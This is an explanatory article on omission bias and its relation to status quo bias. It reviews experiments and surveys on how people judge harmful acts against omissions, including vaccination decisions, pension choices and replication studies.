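# Omission bias and its relation to status quo bias

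## Two biases that usually point the same way

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal or greater harm done by knowingly not acting. It is easy to mistake for status quo bias, a preference for keeping things as they are, because a person who does nothing usually changes nothing.

An employer offers its staff a new pension fund, and anyone who wants it ticks a box on a form. In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov (1994) gave university students a similar choice, in which the present fund earns 7% this year and should earn 8% next year, while the new fund should earn 9% next year. The new fund is better on those figures, but someone might still leave the box blank, and either bias would produce that choice. They may be attached to the fund they already have, which is status quo bias. Or they may show omission bias, disliking a step that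 could turn out badly and feeling that they would blame themselves less if a fund they had merely stayed in did poorly.

### The terms

An act, or commission, is doing something that changes what would otherwise have happened. An omission is knowingly not acting when one could have acted, so an employee who never saw the pension form has not made an omission. A decade after the pension study, Baron and Ritov's *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* defined omission bias as a preference for harm caused by omissions over "equal or lesser harm caused by acts". *The omission strategy* points out that researchers have used the term both for people's preference for omissions in their own choices and for their milder view of other people's omissions, as when they think worse of a poisoner than of someone who withholds the antidote.

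The status quo is the state of affairs before the choice. Status quo bias means favouring an option more than its merits explain because it keeps that state. An employee who stays put to avoid a large transfer fee is therefore not showing the bias. Whether an option keeps the status quo also depends on which feature of the present is meant. Doing nothing about the pension keeps the same fund but not the same 7%.

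Psychologists generally treat the two biases as separate. The 2003 review *The psychology of doing nothing* lists them as two of four ways people avoid decisions. The other two are putting off a choice and passing up an offer after missing a better one.

### The two investors

In 1982 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a scenario about regret, which Kahneman and Miller reprinted in 1986. Mr. Paul owns shares in company A. During the past year he considered switching to company B but decided against it. He now learns that he would have been $1,200 better off if he had switched. Mr. George owned shares in company B and switched to company A. He now learns that he would have been $1,200 better off if he had kept his shares in company B. Of 138 people, 92% thought George would feel more regret and 8% thought Paul would.

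Both men now hold the same shares and have missed the same sum. They differ only in how they got there. George both acted and gave up what he had, so the extra regret could come from either. Feldman, Kutscher and Yay (2020), in *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making*, note that "action" in this story means departing from an earlier decision and "inaction" means keeping to it.

The size of the effect is less settled than the 92% suggests. Feldman and Albarracín (2016), in *Norm theory and the action-effect*, gave 76 Americans a version of the story in which the investors were traders at a firm who had each missed a gain of $1,000,000. When the story didn't indicate what the firm expected, 72% thought the trader who had switched would feel more regret. The figure was 88% for a firm that prized caution and 56% for one that prized action. These numbers are rough because each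 group had only about 25 people, but in two of their three further experiments a norm in favour of acting reversed the result, and people expected more regret from the trader who had stayed put.

### Making an option the current one

Research on status quo bias began with choices rather than feelings. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students, mostly first-year MBA students, a questionnaire of imaginary decisions. Some students read a neutral version of a problem, in which every option was new, while others read a version in which one option was already in place. No student answered two versions of the same problem, so the comparison is between groups.

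In one problem, the student has inherited money from a great-uncle. In the neutral version, the inheritance is a large sum of cash to invest. In the other version, the great-uncle had already put much of the money into one of four investments, and the student must decide whether to change the portfolio. The student also reads that taxes and commissions on any change are insignificant, which removes an obvious reason for keeping the portfolio as it is.

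| Investment | Share choosing it when already held | Share choosing it when all options were new | Share choosing it when another was already held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |
| Moderate-risk company | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| Treasury securities | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| High-risk company | 28% | 18% | 21% |

Every investment was most popular when the student already held it. But the groups were small (the 47% is nine of 19 students), and the gap between the first and last columns is statistically significant only for municipal bonds. The results of the whole questionnaire are better evidence. Samuelson and Zeckhauser tested 66 options in sets of two, three or four, and in 46 cases the option was most popular as the status quo, less popular in the neutral version and least popular as an alternative to the status quo. Some of the differences were large. For example, 52%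 of students chose a plan to spend 70% of a road-safety budget on cars and 30% on highways when it was the current policy, compared with 18% in the neutral version and 16% when another split was current.

They also fitted a line to all the results. If *N* is the share of people who choose an option in the neutral version, then its expected share is

- 0.17 + 0.83*N* when it is the status quo, and
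- 0.83*N* when something else is.

If two options would split a neutral vote evenly, making one of them the status quo would shift the split to about 59 to 41 in its favor. Unpopular options gain the most from being the status quo because the bonus of 0.17 does not grow with *N*.

Because imaginary decisions have no real consequences, Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at the health plans of Harvard University's employees. In 1980, Blue Cross/Blue Shield insured 62% of them. Rival plans then grew, mostly by attracting new staff. By 1986, among employees aged 21 to 31, 6.4% of recent enrollees had chosen the standard Blue Cross plan, compared with 27.4% of those who had enrolled in 1979 or earlier. Among those aged 52 to 61, the figures were 24.7% and 50.0%, and the gaps were similar in the two age groups in between. In an ordinary year, only 3% or 4% of employees changed plans.

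New staff had no plan to keep, which makes them a reasonable comparison group, but they may have differed from existing staff in other ways. For example, a long-standing member might lose a trusted doctor by switching to a rival plan. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper plan that kept the free choice of doctor, 466 of its members switched to it within a year, far more than switched to any competitor, so some of the apparent inertia was probably loyalty to a doctor.

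The questionnaire results have mostly held up. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the problems in a preregistered study with two samples of Americans, 311 and 316 people. They found the bias in the road-safety budget, the inheritance and a choice between college jobs, although many of the differences for single options in the inheritance and job problems were not statistically significant. They found little or no bias in the choice of colour for a new station wagon, where the 1988 students had shown a clear effect. They suggest this is because changing the colour takes only a word to the dealer and carries no uncertainty, whereas people may suspect hidden drawbacks in a change of job or budget. If that is right, part of what the other problems measure is sensible caution about change.

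### Which choices could tell the biases apart

Samuelson and Zeckhauser define the status quo option as "doing nothing or maintaining one's current or previous decision". This definition combines inaction with keeping the status quo, which need to be separated. Students ticked a box whichever option they preferred, but in the story the heir who keeps the bonds does nothing and the heir who sells them acts. Psychologists call two factors confounded when they always vary together in a study, making it impossible to tell which one has the effect.

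The pension form shows what is missing. There are four possible combinations, and ordinary choices fill only the two in bold.

| | Keeps the status quo | Changes the status quo |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | **Leave the form blank and stay in the old fund** | Leave the form blank and let the employer move the savings to the new fund |
| Act | Return the form in order to stay in the old fund | **Tick the box and move to the new fund** |

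On the usual form, both biases favour leaving the box blank. But if the employer will move everyone to the new fund unless they object, omission bias favours saying nothing, while status quo bias favours objecting to stay in the current fund. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-Quo and Omission Biases*, used scenarios like this, in which change happens unless someone acts.

### Three forms of omission bias

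The confound affects some of the evidence for omission bias more than the rest, because researchers have found the bias in three forms. Baron and Ritov distinguish these forms by what people compare.

In the simplest form of omission bias, people judge the same bad outcome less harshly when it follows an omission than when it follows an act. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, found this using stories about a tennis player who either recommends a dish that will make his rival ill or keeps quiet while the rival orders it. The comparison needs two stories, one where the act leads to the worse outcome and one where the omission does, because the two options within a single choice lead to different outcomes.

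People may also prefer an omission that does more harm than the act would, as when they refuse a vaccine that would kill fewer children than the disease. Baron and Ritov call this a reversal because the difference between act and omission flips how people would otherwise rank the two options.

In the remaining form, the tradeoff, the act would make things better in one way and worse in another, with no clear advantage overall, and people favour the omission. Many examples come from buying and selling, where owners commonly ask more for a thing than they would pay to get it.

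The two biases are hardest to separate in tradeoffs. In the tradeoff studies that Baron and Ritov review, changing the status quo required action and keeping it did not, so either bias would explain the result. The tennis story has less of this problem because the rival falls ill in both endings, so neither preserves the state of affairs before dinner. The vaccine case falls in between, because children die whichever option the parent takes, but refusing a new vaccine also means carrying on as before.

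### Reference points, losses and norms

Psychologists have used the same few ideas to explain both biases. One is the reference point, the outcome against which people perceive other outcomes as gains or losses. Both funds offer a gain next year if the reference point is the 7% that the pension fund earns today, but only the new fund does if the reference point is the 8% that will follow from doing nothing.

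Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Someone choosing between two new jobs, one better paid and the other closer to home, might find them equally attractive. A loss-averse person who already holds either job will refuse to swap, because what they would give up matters more to them than what they would get.

In their 1986 norm theory, Kahneman and Miller proposed that people have stronger feelings about an outcome when its causes seem abnormal, because they can easily imagine the normal course of events instead. On this account, acts tend to seem abnormal because it is easier to imagine not having done something than to imagine having done something one didn't do.

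So George can easily imagine having left his shares alone, which makes him regret the switch more. Feldman and colleagues object that Kahneman and Miller never explained why inaction should be normal. It may not be normal in a firm that expects its traders to act.

Each of these ideas applies to both biases. Loss aversion needs a reference point, which could be the status quo or the outcome of doing nothing. Likewise, switching shares may seem abnormal because it is an action or because it is a change.

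### Why "bias" is a disputed word

Baron and Ritov call this pattern of choice a bias because it "prevents us from achieving our goals", meaning goals about how things turn out. They do not claim that people are breaking a rule they accept. Many people know that they treat acts and omissions differently and would do so again.

*Nonconsequentialist decisions* (Baron, 1994) applies the same kind of standard to decisions more generally, and the journal published it with commentaries and a reply. The disagreement is about what people's goals are. A parent who wants only the best chance of a child's survival but refuses the safer option has clearly failed by their own standard. But someone who believes that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it cares about more than the outcome, and may deny that they made a mistake. The pension form doesn't raise this problem, because ticking a box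 wrongs nobody, and a saver who wants the higher return but leaves the form blank ends up with less money.

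## Experiments and surveys on harmful acts and omissions

### The tennis player and the witness

Spranca and colleagues gave students a story in which John West, the best tennis player at his club, has reached the final of its annual tournament. His opponent, Ivan Lendl, is a professional who will almost certainly beat him. The winner gets $20,000 and the loser $10,000. The finalists have dinner together the night before, and John knows that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the club's house dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the house dressing and Ivan orders it. In another, Ivan orders it unprompted and John says nothing, though he realises that a warning would change Ivan's mind. In both, Ivan gets a stomach ache and John wins the match.

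In a companion story, Ellen sees a car accident in her small town. She knows Lyle, the driver at fault, and does not want him punished. She either tells the police that the other driver failed to stop or tells them nothing, and in both cases the police fine the wrong man.

Fifty-seven students at the University of Pennsylvania read all the endings side by side, rated John and Ellen from 0 (not immoral) to −100, and wrote out their reasons. In the tennis story, 65% rated John's silence as less bad than his recommendation, and only one person rated an omission as worse than an act. In the witness story, 68% rated Ellen's silence as less bad, and nobody rated it as worse. Among the students who drew a distinction, the gap averaged about 28 points and ranged from 1 to 70. Asked to imagine sitting on a jury, 34 students said they would make John pay Ivan more for recommending the dressing than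 for keeping quiet, and 14 said they would make him pay the same.

People often have good reason to judge harmful acts more harshly than omissions, because someone who does harm usually meant to, while someone who fails to prevent it may not have thought about it. The stories state what John and Ellen know and want, and Spranca and colleagues counted students as unbiased if they explained their ratings by a difference in intention. A reader could still suspect that John wanted the result a little less in the version where he stays silent.

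Experiment 2 addressed this suspicion. In the ending where John stays silent, he is now about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it himself. Of 36 people, 33 agreed that John's intention was the same in both endings, and 10 of those 33 still thought the recommendation more immoral. None thought the silence more immoral. For a similar version of Ellen's story, 5 of 33 thought the action more immoral. So the effect persists in at most a third of people who agree that the intentions are equal. It is hard to say how much of the drop is due to intention, because the researchers also left out the outcome and changed how they asked the question.

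The same 36 people also read about a mechanic who sees a runaway train and can switch it to another track. Of the 32 who gave usable answers, 21 thought it worse to switch the train from two workmen towards three than to let it roll towards three, and none thought the opposite. When the train ended up heading for two men, ten people thought better of the mechanic who had switched it away from three, and nine thought better of the one who had let it roll towards two. If people saw more intention behind acts than omissions, they would have judged the good act better as well as the bad act worse, so this can't fully explain the results.

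### What people think the difference is

Among the students who judged John less harshly for staying silent than for speaking, 26 answered the questions about causation clearly. Of these, 22 said that John played a bigger causal role when he spoke and that this justified their ratings. One student wrote that the silent John "doesn't plant the seed".

Spranca and colleagues then wrote stories to test which features of an omission affected people's judgments. In one, a soldier wants to miss a radio message that would send him on a difficult mission. In one version, the antenna is pointing the wrong way and he leaves it. In the other, he happens to be standing where he blocks the antenna and he doesn't move. Both are omissions, but 14 of 27 people rated them differently, judging the soldier who blocked the antenna more harshly. If he had been somewhere else, the badly aimed antenna would still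 have missed the message, but the blocked one would have received it.

Across these stories, people gave weight to physical movement, to whether something else was also causing the harm, and to whether the harm would have happened if the person had been absent or unaware. They cared much less about whether anyone could detect the behaviour or whether the person could repeat it. Spranca and colleagues think none of the features people relied on should count, since John, Ellen and the soldier were all present and knew what they were doing. In most of their experiments, most people drew no distinction between acts and omissions.

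### Choosing between two risks

John wants to make someone ill, but no one in Experiment 4 intends harm. The choice is whether to treat an infection that has a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage. The treatment would remove that risk but has a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. Other versions swap the two probabilities. Forty-eight students rated each option from −100 to 100, imagining themselves as a physician, as the patient and as a public health official. Their average ratings in the physician's role were as follows:

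| | 15% risk of brain damage | 20% risk of brain damage |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 63 | −38 |
| Treat | 53 | −52 |

The size of the risk mattered far more than anything else. But at either level of risk, doing nothing scored 10 to 14 points higher than treating, and the average advantage over the three roles was 16 points. This advantage seldom changed which option scored higher. When treatment was safer, 13% of comparisons still favoured doing nothing, and when doing nothing was safer, 2% favoured treatment. One student who favoured the riskier option explained that with treatment "the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred".

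Ritov and Baron's *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990) examined the same kind of choice in experiments on vaccination. People imagined a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but could itself kill some children. Each person then stated the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate their own child.

Because the vaccine gives complete protection, it makes a child safer whenever its risk of death is below the flu's, which is 10 in 10,000. If the vaccine kills 5 in 10,000, refusing it doubles the child's chance of dying. Yet according to a summary that Baron and Ritov gave a few years later, most people set the highest vaccine risk they would accept well below 9 in 10,000. Among these reluctant people, the average limit was about 5, and some would accept no risk at all.

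Ritov and Baron also told people that deaths from the vaccine would occur only in a "risk group" of children with a hidden susceptibility, and that parents had no access to a test for it. The overall death rate was the same as before, so a parent who knew nothing more about their child faced the same odds. People still became more reluctant to vaccinate, though not because they assumed their own child was in the group. A risk group for flu deaths had no such effect. Ritov and Baron attribute the reluctance to a habit of finding out whether a child is at special risk before doing something to the child. The habit is normally prudent, but serves no purpose here because nobody can find out.

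People were much less reluctant to vaccinate when they learned that the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would have killed anyway. This suggests that much of their reluctance comes from the possibility of killing a child who would have lived if the parent had done nothing.

It may also matter whose life is at stake. Scientific American described an online study in which 2,400 people imagined a flu with a 10% chance of being fatal and a vaccine with a 5% chance of being fatal. People in the role of a parent, a doctor or a medical director chose the vaccine more often than people deciding for themselves, and answers to a question about chemotherapy showed a similar pattern. In Experiment 4, by contrast, the preference for doing nothing was, if anything, largest for the public health official, though the three roles did not differ reliably.

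### Parents and whooping cough

*Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination* (Asch, Baron and colleagues, 1994) examined a decision that parents had faced in real life, with real consequences, rather than one about an imaginary epidemic. The decision was whether to vaccinate their children against pertussis, or whooping cough. The researchers mailed surveys to 200 subscribers to a magazine that had printed articles both for and against the vaccine. They asked parents what they believed about the vaccine and the disease, and what they had done or planned to do about vaccination. They also included questions to detect omission bias in the parents' reasoning.

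Of the 103 parents who replied, 43 had not vaccinated their children or would not. These parents were more likely to believe that vaccinating was more dangerous than not vaccinating. They were also more likely to show omission bias on the test questions, even after the researchers controlled for parents' stated beliefs about the vaccine's dangers (p = 0.004).

So parents did not refuse the vaccine only because they thought it riskier, at least as far as a few survey questions can measure such beliefs. But the survey can't establish that omission bias led anyone to refuse. Parents who refused for some other reason, such as distrust of doctors, might have defended their decision later by saying that it is worse to cause harm than to let it happen. The survey also can't be used to estimate how common the bias is, because nearly half of those who received it didn't reply, and a readership in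 which four in ten refuse a standard vaccine is not typical of parents. It does show that parents' answers to hypothetical questions are associated with what they report doing about the vaccine.

*When taking action means accepting responsibility*, a later study of parents, has a similar limitation. It links stronger omission bias to lower trust in medical providers and a lower priority on vaccination, and suggests that parents are reluctant to vaccinate because they expect to feel guilty if a vaccine they agreed to has side effects.

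*The omission strategy* proposes more generally that people choose omissions because they know others will condemn them less. The guilt parents expected to feel in *When taking action means accepting responsibility* fits that idea, although guilt is self-blame rather than condemnation by others.

### Is there a general preference for doing nothing?

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, argued that the vaccine studies had not shown that people are generally reluctant to vaccinate, or that such reluctance would be a bias. They gave 103 students and 192 other adults a choice in which the vaccine and the disease were equally risky. Anyone with even a slight preference for omissions should then refuse the vaccine, but a clear majority in both groups chose to vaccinate.

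They attributed the earlier results partly to how researchers had asked the question. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, summarise the complaint that it is simpler and perhaps more accurate to ask people whether they would vaccinate than to make them balance one probability against another. Someone who names a limit of 5 in 10,000 because the arithmetic is confusing gives the same answer as someone who would really refuse at 6. A person who won't contemplate any chance of killing a child may also answer zero without comparing the two risks.

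Connolly and Reb also found that people's intentions followed the regret they expected to feel if things went badly. Some expected to regret having vaccinated, and others expected to regret not having done so. Few people mentioned action or inaction when they explained their choices. This fits poorly with the idea that people dislike acting as such. It is less of a problem for the broader claim that acts and omissions feel different, because people can be influenced by a distinction without mentioning it.

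Patt and Zeckhauser (2000) had found the opposite tendency in *Action Bias and Environmental Decisions*. When told they could help one of two sites, people preferred to improve one rather than stop the other from deteriorating, even though the wording made it arbitrary which site counted as improved and which as preserved. Some even chose to produce a gain when it meant imposing a loss elsewhere. Patt and Zeckhauser called this action bias, a liking for action that people carry over into situations where the usual reasons for acting don't apply.

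Evidence of a bias towards action also comes from outside questionnaires, in the behaviour of goalkeepers. They dive at penalty kicks when they would do better to stay in the middle of the goal, according to *Action bias*, an entry in an online guide to behavioural economics. The entry adds that people may be readier to act after an earlier bad outcome, because doing nothing would then look like a failure to put things right. Ritov, a psychologist who has also documented omission bias, was one of the researchers behind the goalkeeper study. Spranca and colleagues had already noticed a few people who said it was better to do something than to wait passively for an epidemic, and suspected that this intuition might prevail wherever people expect action.

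In *Are actions better than inactions?*, Sunderrajan and Albarracín (2021) proposed, based on four experiments, that people like action more than inaction when they have no other information. They use "action" to mean effortful behaviour and "inaction" to mean something closer to rest. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the tennis story, because a person can think well of activity in general and still judge someone more harshly for actively making a rival ill.

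Baron and Ritov replied to the critics in 2004 with new data. Using methods they considered free of the earlier faults, they again found omission bias, though they agreed that some people show action bias instead. They also argued that the bias can matter even if most people do not show it. If a substantial minority refuse a vaccine that would make their children safer, the disease can keep spreading and those children face needless danger. The two sides are closer on this point than their conclusions suggest, because a majority can favour vaccinating at equal risk while a sizeable minority opposes it, and none of the experiments by Spranca and colleagues required everyone to be biased.

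Baron and Ritov also tested a rival explanation that Prentice and Koehler proposed in *A Normality Bias in Legal Decision Making*: people may judge departures from normal practice more harshly, and acts are often such departures. Skipping a routine test is an abnormal omission, so a bias towards the normal would lead people to judge a doctor more harshly for it, while omission bias would not. Baron and Ritov found a small bias towards the normal, but not one large enough to account for the omission bias in their data.

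They found that people mostly distinguish direct from indirect causation, rather than acting from not acting. A vaccine can kill a child directly, but if a parent refuses the vaccine and the child dies of the disease, the virus kills the child and the parent has only failed to stop it. This matches what the students had said about John and the soldier, where another cause was at work or the harm would have happened without them. It also implies that people will judge some acts less harshly, if those acts cause harm through a longer chain of events. *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* (2021) reports two preregistered replications of an earlier experiment on this preference for indirect harm, one with 46 students in Hong Kong and one with 314 Americans. Both found the preference, though at about two thirds of its original strength.

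### Later checks

Jamison and colleagues repeated the tennis and witness stories with 313 Americans in a preregistered study. The students in 1991 had read the endings side by side, which might have prompted them to look for a difference, so each person in the new study saw only one ending of each story. People still rated the acts as more immoral than the omissions, with a *d* of 0.45 for John and 0.47 for Ellen. The statistic *d* is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.45 means the average rating of the act is harsher than about two thirds of the ratings of the omission. People also awarded the victims more compensation after an act.

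Spranca and colleagues had foreseen that people shown only one ending might infer more intent to harm from John's recommendation than from his silence. Participants in the replication did see more intent in the acts than in the omissions, with a *d* of 0.28 for John and 0.58 for Ellen, so part of the difference in blame may reflect perceived intent, which most moral views would accept as relevant. The replication is good evidence that people judge such acts more harshly than omissions even when they see only one of the two. Experiment 2, though small, is still better evidence that they do so when intentions are equal.

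People thought that John and Ellen would regret their silence slightly more than their acts (*d* of 0.18 and 0.26), the reverse of the pattern in the story of the two investors. Jamison and colleagues suggest that readers may have imagined that a schemer would be sorry not to have done more to get his way, or may have been unwilling to credit someone who had behaved worse with remorse. Either way, the regret that people expect after an unlucky investment is a poor guide to how they see someone who intended harm.

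This is the only replication of Spranca and colleagues listed in the atlas kept by FORRT, an open-science group. Some newer evidence comes from a set of moral stories that psychologists wrote to compare the effects of harmful intentions and harmful outcomes. Tahamata and Tseng (2025) find omission bias with these stories and note that earlier studies using them had never reported it. Those studies may therefore have mistaken some of the effect of acting for an effect of intention or outcome.

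Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined the results of 21 samples from 13 articles. The average effect was a *g* of 0.45, where *g* is *d* with a small correction for sample size. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.77, so the true average could be slight or large. There were some signs of publication bias, meaning that studies that found no effect may have gone unpublished, but the effect remained after most corrections for it. Yeung and colleagues had too few articles to determine what makes the bias stronger or weaker. They found larger effects for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions, which were the focus of Connolly and Reb's criticism.

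## Experiments that separate inaction from the status quo

### When change comes unless someone acts

In ordinary choices, doing nothing preserves the status quo and acting changes it. Ritov and Baron's 1992 study used stories in which things would change unless somebody acted, as when an employer moves everyone to a new fund except those who object. In these stories, omission bias would favor letting the change happen, while status quo bias would favor preventing it.

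People in the study reacted more strongly to a bad outcome when an action had caused it, whether or not the status quo had been preserved. This result implies that an employee who objected to the transfer and then saw the old fund do badly would feel worse than one who let the transfer happen and did equally badly. It also suggests that Mr. George's extra regret comes from acting rather than from giving up his shares in company B.

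Choices followed the same pattern. When people had to act to keep the status quo but not to give it up, they favoured giving it up. When both options required action, they showed no preference for the status quo, according to Baron and Ritov's 1994 summary. When both options changed the status quo, people still preferred the one that required no action.

The 1992 study also included a matching task, in which people name the value that would make two options equally good instead of choosing between them. An employee might say what interest a new fund would have to pay to be as good as the present one. Someone attached to the present fund should ask for more than it pays. But naming a figure doesn't move any money, so a dislike of acting can't affect the answer. Ritov and Baron found no status quo bias in this task. This is weaker evidence than the choices, because choosing and matching can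 also give different answers for other reasons.

Ritov and Baron concluded in 1992 that omission bias is at least part of what researchers had been calling status quo bias. By 1994 they said that status quo bias was "largely" omission bias. On this view, the participants in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's study who imagined inheriting bonds from a great-uncle kept them mostly because selling would have required action.

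Schweitzer (1994), in *Disentangling status-quo and omission effects*, found omission bias in choices that had no status quo option, as Ritov and Baron had. But he also found status quo bias in choices that had no omission option, where they had found none. Baron and Ritov accepted that the usual measure of status quo bias probably mixes a general bias towards omissions with a bias towards the status quo that appears only in some cases.

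### Changing the current interest rate

They then found an effect of the second kind in their own pension experiment. Sixty-three students rated how advisable each option was, from −100 to 100. When the fund pays 7% now and next year's options are 8% for staying and 9% for switching, neither option keeps the current rate, so wanting to keep earning the same amount is no reason to prefer either.

Now change only the current rate. If the fund pays 8% today, staying keeps the rate where it is. If it pays 9% today, switching does, and a saver who wants to go on earning 9% has to tick the box. Next year's returns are the same in all three versions. Baron and Ritov also reversed them, so that staying sometimes earned 9% and switching 8%. The average ratings for the versions in which one option kept the rate were as follows:

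| Rate now | Rate next year | Rating if the saver stays | Rating if the saver switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8% | 4 | −17 |
| 8% | 9% | 66 | 54 |
| 9% | 8% | −20 | −38 |
| 9% | 9% | 61 | 48 |

Within each row, the outcome is the same but staying scores 12 to 21 points higher than switching, which shows omission bias. To measure the status quo effect, Baron and Ritov compared the rows in which the rate stays the same with the rows in which it changes. Options that kept the rate the same scored 8.4 points higher on average. In a parallel story about a trade policy and the unemployment rate in one industry, the difference was 6.7 points. Staying and switching preserved the rate equally often, so omission bias can't have produced either difference.

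The table also suggests that this effect comes from loss aversion rather than a preference for the current rate itself. An 8% return scored 21 to 24 points lower when the fund was already paying 9% than when it was paying 8%. A 9% return scored only 5 or 6 points higher when it was an improvement on 8%. People minded a fall much more than they welcomed a rise of the same size, as loss aversion predicts if they take the current rate as their reference point.

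When the students rated how they would feel about outcomes nobody could have foreseen, the advantage of keeping the rate shrank to 4.4 points for pensions and 1.0 for unemployment. Neither figure was statistically significant.

There is reason for some caution about the omission bias in this experiment. About half the students rated the act and the omission the same in any one comparison, and the unemployment story showed no clear overall preference for omissions. More importantly, a saver who stays keeps the same fund even if the rate changes, so the gap between the two columns could partly reflect attachment to the old fund.

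### A medicine with and without a default

Baron and Ritov dealt with this problem in their last experiment. Eighty-nine students imagined having high cholesterol and taking a medicine for it. Their level would change next year whatever they did, and every available medicine had the same cost and side effects. In one set of questions, they had to choose between staying with the current medicine and switching, and neither would happen by default. In the other set, the pharmacy would keep supplying the current medicine unless they asked their doctor to change the prescription.

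With the automatic supply, 44% of students rated omissions higher on balance and 22% rated acts higher. Without it, 30% favoured staying and 25% favoured switching, a difference that chance could easily produce. Baron and Ritov concluded that people object to acts because they are acts, not because they change the status quo.

The average ratings are less decisive. Doing nothing was rated about 4.5 points better than switching when there was an automatic supply, and staying was rated about 3.5 points better than switching when there wasn't. The contrast between the two sets of questions depends on how many students leaned each way, and it would be stronger if the averages had differed more as well. They did for the options that led to the higher cholesterol level, where acting worsened ratings more than change alone did.

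A status quo effect appeared for pensions but not for medicines, possibly because different things stayed the same. The saver could keep an interest rate, which is what a saver cares about. The patient could keep a pill that was no better than any other, but not the cholesterol level.

### What each explanation predicts

If norm theory is right, an act should seem especially bad when it turns out worse than the alternative and especially good when it turns out better. Baron and Ritov tested this on 62 students at an Israeli university with a new version of the two-investor scenario. Both men made 6,000 shekels, one by keeping his shares and the other by switching. When the other shares would have earned 4,000 shekels more, 68% of students thought the man who had kept his shares would feel better. When the men had ended up with the better of the two returns, only 39% thought so, and 58% picked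 the man who had switched.

The same asymmetry appeared in most of the later comparisons, including the cholesterol questions, which is good evidence for norm theory. But the theory does not explain why staying in the pension fund also scored higher when it led to the better return. If acts only intensified reactions, switching to a 9% fund should have scored higher than staying in a 9% fund.

Loss aversion can explain a preference for inaction if people judge an act against the outcome of doing nothing, because the losses from acting then weigh more than equal gains. It can also explain reluctance to vaccinate, as long as people count deaths from the vaccine separately from deaths from the disease. Each death the vaccine causes then counts as a loss and weighs more than a death it prevents.

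Suppose a parent counts each vaccine death as two flu deaths. The flu kills 10 in 10,000 children and the vaccine kills *v* in 10,000. The parent will vaccinate as long as 2*v* is no more than 10, so they will accept a vaccine risk of up to 5 in 10,000. That matches the average limit among the reluctant people in the 1990 study, but it doesn't fit those who would accept no risk at all. Even a parent who counted each vaccine death as ten flu deaths would accept a risk of 1 in 10,000, and no finite weight brings the limit down to zero. People who accept no risk must be giving no weight to the flu deaths that the vaccine prevents, or following a rule against causing a death.

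Baron and Ritov looked for more direct signs that people take the omission as their reference point, and the results were mixed. If they do, both options in a pair should score higher when doing nothing leads to the worse outcome, because the act then looks like a gain. The ratings showed this pattern in the pension and cholesterol experiments. People should also tend to rate the omission at zero, but they gave zeros to acts about as often. In the pension and unemployment stories, the zeros went mainly to options that left the current rate unchanged, so at least some people were measuring from the status quo.

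The remaining explanation is that people judge every outcome against the status quo but give more weight to what acts bring about. If both options would make things worse than the status quo, the harm done by the act should count for more, and people should prefer the omission. If both would make things better, the act's benefit should count for more, and the preference should shrink or reverse. Changing the status quo while holding the outcomes fixed tests this. The change made no difference to how people judged the two investors: 68% favoured the man who had kept his shares, whether both men made money or both lost it. In the pension and unemployment stories, 47% of students leaned the predicted way and 42% leaned the other way.

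The one apparent success came from an experiment on vaccination. Forty-one students read forecasts of the flu death rate in the coming year for vaccinated and unvaccinated children. The forecast for unvaccinated children was always 10 deaths in 10,000, while the current death rate was 5, 10 or 15 in 10,000, depending on the question. Because the forecast of 10 deaths never changed, the current rate should not have mattered. Yet students put their chance of vaccinating at 52% on average when the current rate was high and 47% when it was low. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, because a forecast of 10 deaths is an improvement on 15 but a deterioration from 5.

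To find out why, Baron and Ritov gave 29 more people similar questions and asked them to explain any difference in their answers. Sixteen were more willing to vaccinate when the current death rate was higher. Six of them said that past deaths were a guide to future ones, so they were in effect correcting the forecast. Another six mentioned the current rate without saying why it mattered, and the other four gave unclear or irrelevant reasons. Nobody said that the effects of acting deserved more weight. Baron and Ritov concluded that the result was probably an artifact, which seems right, although people cannot always report why they chose as they did.

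Omission bias appeared in the vaccine questions even though the death rate without vaccination often differed from the current one, so refusing did not always preserve the present level of risk. When the vaccine would kill 5 in 10,000 and the current and forecast flu death rates were both 10 in 10,000, 34% of students said they would probably not vaccinate. About a fifth said so even when the vaccine would kill 1 in 10,000.

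Baron and Ritov thought a simple rule would cover most of their findings: avoid acts that do harm compared with doing nothing, even if they do enough good to make up for it. The rule fits the vaccine refusals, including the absolute ones. It does not cover the cases in which people preferred an omission that led to the better outcome, which Baron and Ritov said they could not explain.

### Inertia, coins and banknotes

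In *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, Gal (2006) proposed that people keep the status quo unless they have a motive to change it, and that they often have none because their preferences are vague. He therefore argued that status quo bias is not evidence for loss aversion, though economists have often cited it as such. For example, someone may have no clear preference between a mug and any sum from $3 to $7. If they own the mug, they won't sell it for less than $7, and if they don't, they won't pay more than $3. This gap looks like loss aversion even though the person gives losses no extra weight.

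Gal tested the idea with an exchange that involved nothing to lose. He asked 110 students to imagine that they owned a quarter minted in Denver or Philadelphia and could swap it, with no real effort, for one minted in the other city. More than 85% kept their coin. Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, repeated the test with 149 people online who were due to receive a $20 bill and could swap it for another. Some of them could also answer that they had no preference. People again tended to keep the original bill.

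A very small motive can overcome this inertia. Gal cites an experiment by the psychologist Gretchen Chapman in which most people agreed to trade something they owned for an identical item when they received a nickel for doing so. They were less willing to trade for something similar, and less willing still for something quite different. This fits Gal's account, because five cents is enough reason to choose between identical things but not between things that are hard to compare.

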